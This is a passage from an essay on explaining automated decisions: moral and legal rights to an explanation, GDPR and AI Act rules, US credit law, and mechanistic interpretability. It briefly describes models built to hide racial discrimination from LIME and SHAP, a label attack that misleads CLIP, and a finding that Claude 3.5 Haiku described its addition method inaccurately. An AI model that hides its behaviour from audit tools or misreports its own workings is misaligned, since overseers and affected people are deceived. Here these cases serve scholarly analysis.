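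She doesn't think everyone needs a detailed account of their own case. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and might receive a debt notice for the months without work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own files.

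Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions to provide the main rules, the reasons for them, and general information about what causes the outcomes the rules reward. The applicant would learn that the lender counts missed payments, why it does so, and what tends to help people repay loans. Experts would help her use this information free of charge, much as caseworkers help people claim benefits.

Others defend the right to an explanation on different grounds or reject it. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base it on trust, and they deny that a person's consent to the use of her data is complete once she has given it. Taylor argues that a general right would require far more openness from companies than anyone ever demanded of bank managers, and sometimes reasons that automated systems don't have. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in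 *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most popular versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what their supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right.

The charge that explanations are superfluous is plausible when the data are wrong, but less so when the rule is bad. If the applicant could see her file, she would recognise that the missed payments belonged to someone else, without needing to know how the model works. But the file wouldn't show her that missed payments add 40 points, so she could not argue that 40 is too many.

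### Justifying the system

Some critics think the debate concentrates too much on individual decisions. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, imagine a driver who is paralysed in a crash shortly after the manufacturer serviced her car. An investigator describes to her the forces that loosened the wheel and the molecules that broke on impact. The description may be true, but she wanted to know why the wheel came off a car that had just been serviced. Gillis and Simons think that explaining a model to the people it affects is often irrelevant in the same way.

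Gillis and Simons argue that companies should mainly justify their design choices, and should do so to regulators with the information and power to act. For the lender, these choices include the cut-off of 50 and the decision to predict default rather than, say, whether a borrower would recover from a missed payment. A tool that lets applicants change the inputs and watch the score move doesn't show them why the lender made these choices. Gillis and Simons even worry that such tools would satisfy people who should be asking harder questions.

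Taylor similarly recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, that may be enough to object to the decisions, whatever the reasons for them. Outcomes are incomplete evidence in lending, though, because applicants who are refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it.

These proposals seem right about unfair weights and cut-offs, which affect thousands of people and which one applicant can rarely challenge effectively. But a regulator could approve the lender's whole system and still miss an error in one applicant's file, such as a clerk entering another customer's missed payments. Doshi-Velez and colleagues similarly point out that statistics can show that a system is biased but not who is to blame for a particular decision.

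The applicant therefore also needs contestability, the ability to challenge her refusal before someone who can change it. Vredenburgh notes that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is of little use to people who don't know whether to appeal.

### What a stated reason commits a judge to

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a judge lets a tenant stay because the landlord gave him less than thirty days' notice. Her reason applies to every tenant who received less than thirty days' notice, so if another comes before her, she has to let him stay too or point to a relevant difference between the cases.

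Schauer regarded this commitment as real but not absolute, since a later case may contain something that outweighs the original reason. The commitment also explains why judges sometimes prefer to give no reasons, as a reason binds them in cases they haven't seen yet. His later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* gives a sympathetic account of the formal side of law, which sometimes keeps judges from doing what seems best in the case before them.

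The wording of a reason determines how much it commits the person who gives it. If a lender tells an applicant "we refused you because you had missed payments", it implies that missed payments are enough for a refusal, whatever an applicant's income. The reason "because you had missed payments and a low income" does not commit the lender on applicants with only one of these problems. "Because of the overall picture in your file" commits it to almost nothing. A lender that wants to stay free to decide later cases differently will prefer vaguer reasons, which are less useful to the applicant.

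### Judges who rationalise

One objection is that judges may not know why they decided as they did. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call people "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards, and a judge may well reach a result by instinct and then look for a respectable reason. If such reasons are acceptable in law, it seems unfair to reject a model's explanation because it doesn't describe how the model reached its output.

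The usual reply is that a judge's stated reason has legal consequences whether or not it caused the decision. A higher court can overturn the decision if the reason is bad law or doesn't fit the facts. Other people in the same position can cite it in their own cases. Judges know this, so they have some incentive to avoid decisions they can't defend. According to Deeks (2019), judges who use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend still need to give reasons for the sentence and still worry about reversal on appeal. She thinks this encourages them to demand explanations of the software.

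The reply has limits. A prejudiced judge might refuse bail to a defendant from a group he dislikes and cite the lack of a fixed address, a reason that could survive an appeal. It becomes awkward for him only if a defendant he favours also has no fixed address and someone compares the two cases. Even then, judges can often find some difference between cases. A commitment to treat like cases alike is therefore a stronger safeguard where there are many similar cases and good records, as in lending.

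A lender's willingness to stand by an explanation of a model also doesn't excuse inaccuracies in it. A lender can apply an incomplete reason consistently to every applicant and still miss an error in one applicant's file.

### Whether a model's explanation can be binding

Suppose a lender uses a large network and describes it with the simple rule "we refuse anyone with missed payments". Of 1,000 applicants with missed payments, the network refuses 960 and approves 40. If the rule is a surrogate, it is right in 96% of these cases, and the 40 approvals are errors in the explanation, which an analyst would correct to fit the decisions. If the rule is the lender's stated reason, the 40 approvals depart from what the lender told everyone else, and the 960 refused applicants can ask why the lender treated them differently. A lender that takes its stated reason seriously then has to correct the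 decisions or justify an exception.

None of the usual model explanations creates such a commitment by itself. A feature score of 45 for missed payments doesn't imply how the lender will treat anyone else. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that counterfactual explanations assume a stable model, so one that sounds like a promise may not hold if the model changes. A language model could write the applicant a letter giving legal-sounding reasons, but Pasquale and Malgieri (2023) warn against using generated text to justify decisions, because it imitates past human explanations and can't reliably identify the actual grounds. Even if the letter were accurate, nobody would have to follow its reasons in the next case.

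A fixed model can treat like cases differently, even though identical inputs always give identical outputs. In law, two cases are alike if they are the same in every respect that matters, whatever their other differences. A network might approve someone who earns $30,010 and refuse someone with the same record who earns $30,000. And if next year's model adds only 25 points for missed payments, an applicant with that problem alone will score 45 and get the loan, although the lender refused people exactly like him the year before.

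To make an explanation binding, a lender would need to build several things around the model:

- **A stated rule.** The lender publishes the rule that it claims to apply, with its reasons for thinking the rule is appropriate. The rule has to be specific enough that a decision could violate it.
- **A check across like cases.** Software compares every decision with the rule and lists the exceptions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues already propose measuring how often an explanation gives the same result as the model, and a lender could use the same comparison to find applicants it had treated inconsistently. The check has to continue after retraining.
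- **A person answerable for the rule.** Someone with authority examines each exception and either changes the decision or explains why the case is different. That explanation then applies to later applicants too. Gillis and Simons define accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone who can impose a sanction, and a lender or its officers can be under such an obligation in a way that a model can't.

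The main drawback is that the lender may lose some of the network's accuracy. The 40 people the network approved might all have repaid their loans, because it had detected a pattern that nobody can put into words. A lender that always follows the rule turns these people away and has little use for the network, but if it always follows the network, the rule is only a description again. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree with Rudin that readable models are preferable to explanations added afterwards, at least where they are appropriate, and want institutions to accept any loss of accuracy openly. A lender could also follow the rule in most cases and let the network suggest exceptions, but each exception would then need a reason that the lender was willing to apply to everyone else.

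## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

Many lenders have a legal duty to explain their decisions, whether or not applicants also have a moral right to an explanation. In the European Union, the refused applicant could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, and perhaps on the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, she could rely on credit law dating from the 1970s. Applying each of these laws requires deciding what the lender must explain, to whom, and how fully, though none of them mentions feature scores or circuits.

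### What the GDPR left open

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when a contract requires such a decision, but the organisation must then at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but a right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. Recitals guide courts but are not binding by themselves.

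Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that the legislators had mentioned a right to an explanation in a recital but left it out of Article 22. They also read Article 15 narrowly, because Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for what an organisation must tell people around the time it obtains their data, usually before there is any decision to explain. On their reading, a lender only has to describe how its system works in general.

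Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted the distinction between a general description of a system and an explanation of its individual decisions. The loan formula supports this doubt, because anyone with the formula and the applicant's file can work out why she was turned down.

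### A refused phone contract

The dispute reached the EU's highest court after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

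The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also seemed to be false, because it showed CK as a very good credit risk, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

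CK still received no more information, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

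The Vienna court then referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union: what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must receive enough to contest the decision effectively and to check that the explanation is true, and what happens if the information contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### A right to the procedure and principles actually applied

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues were therefore wrong that Article 15 provides no such right, although they were correct that Article 22 does not contain it.

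The Court based part of its argument on a comparison of translations of the GDPR. "Meaningful" in the English version is closer to "useful" in the Dutch, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Polish, and the Court decided that the information must be all of these. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The organisation must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain her result. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

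Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself. A lender that sent the applicant a printout of a billion weights would therefore not meet it, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that the printout is an explanation in the scientific sense. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the lender from explaining it. The Court objects to complex formulas, so the one-line loan score might pass if the lender added a few sentences on how to read it.

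The Court held that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling allows such counterfactual explanations but does not require them, and it doesn't make every counterfactual sufficient. For example, the smallest change that reverses a decision may involve two inputs out of thirty, and a person told only about those two still doesn't know what other data about her the system used.

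The word "actually" also matters because the formula and the two-check program give the same counterfactual explanation for this refusal but use different data. The two-check program stops as soon as it finds missed payments, so if the lender used it, a letter listing the applicant's income among the data used would be false.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

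CK can obtain a copy of her own data and look for errors in it, but she will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation matches the system. The Court did not give her a right to see the formula or a year of other people's scores. It did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result of the actual assessment and, if that result differed from the one it had given her, to explain the difference.

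The Court of Justice only interprets EU law in such cases, so the Vienna court had to decide what CK should receive. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make companies aware of the judgment.

The right covers only decisions within Article 22, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve each result. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), makes this harder by treating the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The wording of the GDPR may also change. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

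### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains an explicit right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it belongs to anyone affected by a decision that meets these conditions:

- The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
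- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the high-risk rules would normally cover the loan score.

The deployer has to give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The lender therefore has to explain its whole decision, including whatever its staff did, and not just the model's output. It might have to tell the refused applicant that a program gave her 100 points, that the clerk had no power to override a score of 50 or more, and that the points came from her low income and missed payments. A lender that bought its model has the same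 duty, although it may know little about how the model works.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. If a program alone refused the applicant, she would use the GDPR. The AI Act is more useful where a person made the decision with the help of a score. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so the decision need not be fully automated. Draft Commission guidelines, as summarised by Kowalski, indicate that adding a clerk would not remove the system from the high-risk list. After *SCHUFA Holding*, though, the GDPR may already cover many of these decisions. The benefit of Article 86 is probably clearest where a credit agency calculates the score and the lender decides, because the applicant could then ask the lender to explain its own decision.

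*The Right to Explanation*, a 2025 paper with the same title as Vredenburgh's, describes Article 86 as innovative but weak on enforceability and accountability. Article 86 doesn't define "main elements" and has no counterpart to the Court's phrase "actually applied".

### Whether the 2026 Omnibus postponed the right

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems that are part of regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

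It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. She could add that the legislators postponed the other duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that a lender doesn't need a technical standard to explain a refusal.

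The revised Article 111 seems to be a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly after it. The exemption covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices, and "operators" includes deployers. Read literally, it frees a private lender from answering Article 86 requests about any system it uses today. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A recital in the Omnibus describes the exemption as giving providers more time, and discusses only placing systems on the market and certifying them. A court might therefore limit the exemption to those matters, but the article's wording is broader.

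The Omnibus did not change the date from which the right applies, but it may have delayed its effect. An applicant refused by a private lender in late 2026 would have a much stronger claim under the GDPR and would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse-action notice, whether a person or a program made the decision. The notice must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender cannot merely say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

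The official commentary on Regulation B comes unusually close to a technical definition of an explanation. The reasons a lender gives for an adverse decision must be factors that it actually considered and, if it used a scoring system, factors that the system scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

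These averages are baselines, and Shapley shares varied so much because of the choice of baseline. Only loan applicants with neither problem pass. Compared with them, the refused applicant is 30 points worse on income and 40 points worse on payments, so both would be principal reasons. A lender that chose a baseline with a low income, so that income received no points, would probably break the rule.

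The two permitted averages can still give different lists. Suppose 90% of applicants have a low income and 10% have missed payments. The average applicant then has 27 points for income and 4 for payments. The refused applicant is only 3 points worse than average on income but 36 points worse on payments, so the lender might mention only the missed payments, although a clean record alone would not get her the loan. The commentary also doesn't explain what to do with the extra 10 points for the combination, because it assumes that each factor has its own points.

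### The withdrawn circulars

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, stated that lenders may not use an algorithm that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

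The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents, through its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the first circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. But NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* reports that the CFPB's general reason for the withdrawal was that its policy was now not to issue guidance, so it probably hasn't restored the circulars by late 2026.

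The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place, so lenders still have a duty to give specific reasons. According to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, in its notice the regulator did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. A court could still conclude that a model's complexity is no defence for failing to give those reasons, but lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's express support for that conclusion.

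### What would satisfy each rule

The three laws compare roughly as follows for the refused applicant. The last three rows are judgments about how the rules would apply, since none of the laws names these methods.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | How the system used her data to reach its result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The refusal |
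| What counts as enough | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain terms | Clear and meaningful explanations | Specific and accurate principal reasons |
| Audience | The applicant, so that she can contest the decision | The applicant | The applicant |
| Shapley ranking | Probably not by itself | Probably not by itself | Probably, with a permitted baseline |
| Counterfactual | Possibly, with a list of the data used | Only in part | Only if it includes every principal reason |
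| Circuit | Only as supporting evidence | Only as supporting evidence | Only as supporting evidence |

A Shapley ranking suits American law best because a notice only has to name the main factors. Under the GDPR, shares of 35 and 45 would leave out the cut-off and the fact that either problem alone was enough for a refusal. CK's case supports the same conclusion, since "equal weighting" also describes how much each factor counted.

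A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the result, but the easiest change may not involve the factors that counted most. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who has large debts and an income slightly too low for approval. "You would have been approved with $500 more income" is true, but it leaves out the debts, which American law would probably treat as a principal reason.

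A circuit diagram of a large network would fail as a letter to the applicant for the same reason as the printout. But circuits could help the lender check whether its plain description is accurate, which matters under any rule about what a system actually did. For example, they might show whether a network used income or only a postcode correlated with it.

For the original formula, a short letter could meet all three standards:

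> A computer program made this decision. It refuses anyone who scores 50 points or more, and you scored 100. Everyone starts at 20. Your low income added 30 points, your missed payments added 40, and having both added another 10. The program would have approved you if you had a higher income and no missed payments, but either one alone would not have been enough.

No letter of this length could fully explain a decision by a network with hundreds of inputs. The lender has to choose what to include, and it has a stake in that choice.

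### When the lender and the applicant are opponents

Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg take this conflict of interest as the starting point of *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). An engineer who uses LIME to find faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself. A lender explaining a refusal to someone who may sue does have a reason to mislead, and most situations in which the law demands an explanation are of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

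1. For a realistic model, different post-hoc methods, or different settings of one method, give different explanations of the same decision.
2. Nothing in the model determines which of these is the correct one.
3. The lender chooses the method and the settings, and can pick the explanation that suits it best.
4. The applicant can't detect this, because she has no access to the model.
5. So post-hoc explanations cannot give her the transparency that the law is meant to secure.

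The first two steps are well supported, since Shapley shares change with the baseline and LIME's coefficients change with the weights. A lender could also go further and design a model to mislead these tools. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race but hid it from both tools. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The models detected the altered inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, while still discriminating against real people.

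One reply is to take the choice away from the lender. Regulation B's commentary partly does this by limiting the comparisons a lender can use. The AI Act and the GDPR have no similar limits, though a regulator could set a method, a baseline and a way of filling in missing facts for a whole industry. This would stop lenders from picking a different method for each applicant, but it would not make the chosen method correct.

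Yadav, Laufer and colleagues offer a technical reply in *ExpProof* (2025). They accept that explanations fail when the parties have opposing interests, and try to fix this with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. The lender first commits to one model without disclosing it. It can then prove to the applicant that it used this model and correctly ran an agreed version of LIME on it. This prevents the lender from swapping models or inventing numbers, while protecting its trade secrets. However, a correctly computed LIME explanation can still approximate the model poorly, and the proof doesn't show that the lender entered the right data.

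The argument is also weaker against counterfactuals than against feature scores. "You would have been approved with a higher income and a clean record" is either true or false of the model, and an authority with access to the model could check it by changing those two entries. The lender can still choose which true counterfactual to report and leave out the applicant's sex, but the authority could test whether sex affected the decision by changing only that entry.

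Bordt and colleagues could argue that an authority able to run such tests no longer needs the lender's explanation, and that is mostly right, but the applicant still needs it. An authority with thousands of refusals is unlikely to examine hers unless she complains, and the lender's letter may be her only way of knowing what to complain about. CK knew that something was wrong because the company had described her as a good credit risk, but she was still waiting for an adequate explanation more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour.

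## Mechanisms in biology and circuits in neural networks

A lender that lists the data its network used needs a way to check that the list is correct. Comparing inputs and outputs is often not enough, because two programs can make the same decisions by different steps. Biologists have long had a similar problem, since different arrangements of parts could produce the same behaviour in an organism. They usually respond by finding the parts responsible for the behaviour and showing how these parts produce it together. Philosophers call this mechanistic explanation, and research on circuits in neural networks largely follows the same method.

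### Parts, activities and gaps

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or pushing. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen similarly defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, so we should expect borderline cases.

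One of Machamer and colleagues' main examples is protein synthesis. A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids in an order that its DNA determines. Messenger RNA, a copy of a stretch of DNA, carries this order to a ribosome, where the cell assembles the protein. Transfer RNA molecules deliver the amino acids. Each transfer RNA forms hydrogen bonds with a matching section of the messenger RNA, so the amino acids line up in the right order and can bond to each other.

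This kind of explanation doesn't need the universal law that Hempel's account requires. Machamer and colleagues think such laws have few, if any, applications in molecular biology. The description of the mechanism still supports conclusions about cases that never occurred, such as how the protein would differ if one unit of the DNA had been different.

Biologists found this mechanism piece by piece. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the source of energy and the place of assembly, but no step that could put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, each fitting one kind of amino acid. This supplied the missing step but was wrong. Ribosomes contain most of a cell's RNA, and this RNA was very similar in species whose DNA was very different. It was therefore unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to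 produce all their different proteins.

Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a mechanism sketch. A complete description has no gaps between the starting and finishing conditions, and for every arrow in the diagram it names an activity that produces the next stage. What counts as complete depends on the field. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds and don't consider an account incomplete because it leaves out quantum physics.

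### Which parts belong to a mechanism

Biologists studying a process in a cell or a brain need a way to exclude the parts that have nothing to do with it. In 2007 Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and if changing the behaviour changes what the part does. For example, damage to a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting a healthy rat in a maze changes the activity of cells in its hippocampus.

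The two halves of the test exclude different things. Cutting off a rat's oxygen would stop it from finding its way, but navigating doesn't change the oxygen in the room. A maze may make the rat's paws dirty, but cleaning them doesn't affect its memory. The heart is harder to exclude, because stopping it ends navigation and running through a maze speeds it up. Researchers therefore also look for specific effects, such as damage that impairs navigation but leaves other abilities intact.

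We can apply the test to the lender's two-check program, which looks at income only if it finds no missed payments. For the refused applicant, the income check never runs and changing it would not affect her refusal, so the check fails both halves of the test. For an applicant with a clean record, the check runs and determines the decision. Whether a part belongs to the mechanism therefore depends on which behaviour someone wants to explain.

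### From a behaviour to a circuit

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way life scientists study organisms. The researchers first specify the behaviour they want to explain. They then break it down into simpler tasks (decomposition), find the part of the network that performs each task (localisation), and change those parts to test their account. Sometimes they also rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned (recomposition).

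Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others. The researchers wanted to explain how certain neurons respond to curves. They made images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and followed the connections back to the input. They found that early neurons detect simple edges and stripes, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine the results.

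However, the neurons might have detected particular curved objects and not curves in general. To rule this out, the researchers showed the network artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on their colour or on whether they were filled in. One of them then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, without training, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. This is strong evidence for their account of the circuit, since a circuit built from a mistaken account would probably have behaved differently.

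Kästner and Crook also describe a use for this kind of knowledge. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. People could not have foreseen this error from ordinary reliability testing. A saliency map could highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it more than on the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

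With this knowledge, one can expect other written words to mislead CLIP too, including words nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook point out how dangerous a similar weakness would be in an airport weapons scanner. The prediction is only rough, though, and researchers would still have to test how large a label has to be and which objects are most at risk.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models are much harder to take apart than the first layers of an image classifier. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. A model of this kind has two main types of layer. Attention layers move information from one word or number in the text to another, and the other layers process the information at each position. The method has five steps:

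1. Train a replacement model, in which 30 million internal features do the work of the neurons in the processing layers. Many of these features respond to something a person can name.
2. Run a prompt through the original model. Copy its attention patterns into the replacement, and add "error nodes" that make up for any remaining difference between the two.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, from which the researchers remove everything that contributes little.
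4. Group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

To find out what a feature did when the model added numbers, the researchers recorded its activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For example, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 should be active for 200 of the sums. The graph for 36 + 59 contained two parallel paths.

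| Stage | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Second number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The model combines the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the nearest to 92. Because these numbers are ten apart, the rough path only needs to give an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum. In the last-digit path, the model works like someone who has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Otherwise its method differs from the one children learn at school, which is the one the model described when the researchers asked how it had got the answer.

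The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a list of academic citations, in which the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 in this text, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

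This is good evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit, because the intervention changed that digit in the predicted way and did not change the decade. The rough path needs a separate test. If the account is right, disturbing that path for 36 + 59 should produce answers such as 85 or 105, which have the right last digit but the wrong size.

### What the method leaves out

In Machamer and colleagues' terms, the account of addition is a sketch. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, though they show where something is missing. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model combined these two numbers and not others. The researchers also don't know how the model recognises that a list of citations requires addition.

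The replacement model can mislead as well. A chain of effects in the graph may not exist in the original model, even if the two models give the same output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore run tests on the original model, but some of these are less informative than they look, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and so guarantees that changes before that layer will agree with the graph. They consider effects on the model's final output the most important evidence, because the technique doesn't produce these automatically.

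The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the published examples from their successes. The addition circuit is therefore evidence that such a mechanism exists in at least some contexts, but it doesn't show how often the model uses it or how much of the model is similarly orderly.

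Researchers can explain a smaller model much more fully. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add whole numbers. They report that they fully verified its algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, including for the rare cases that models often get wrong. This is close to a complete mechanism, but the network performs only one task.

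### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It is model-level. It concerns the network and not the larger system around it, which may include search tools or a program that picks words at random.
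- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist and not to convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show that it is wrong.

These conditions exclude most of the older tools. A surrogate may predict a network's outputs well, but its coefficients don't refer to anything inside the network. The account of the addition circuit is falsifiable, because the intervention on the citation could have produced a year other than 1998. But a strict ban on gaps would exclude even this circuit, one of the field's best-known results, so the definition seems more useful as a statement of what researchers aim for.

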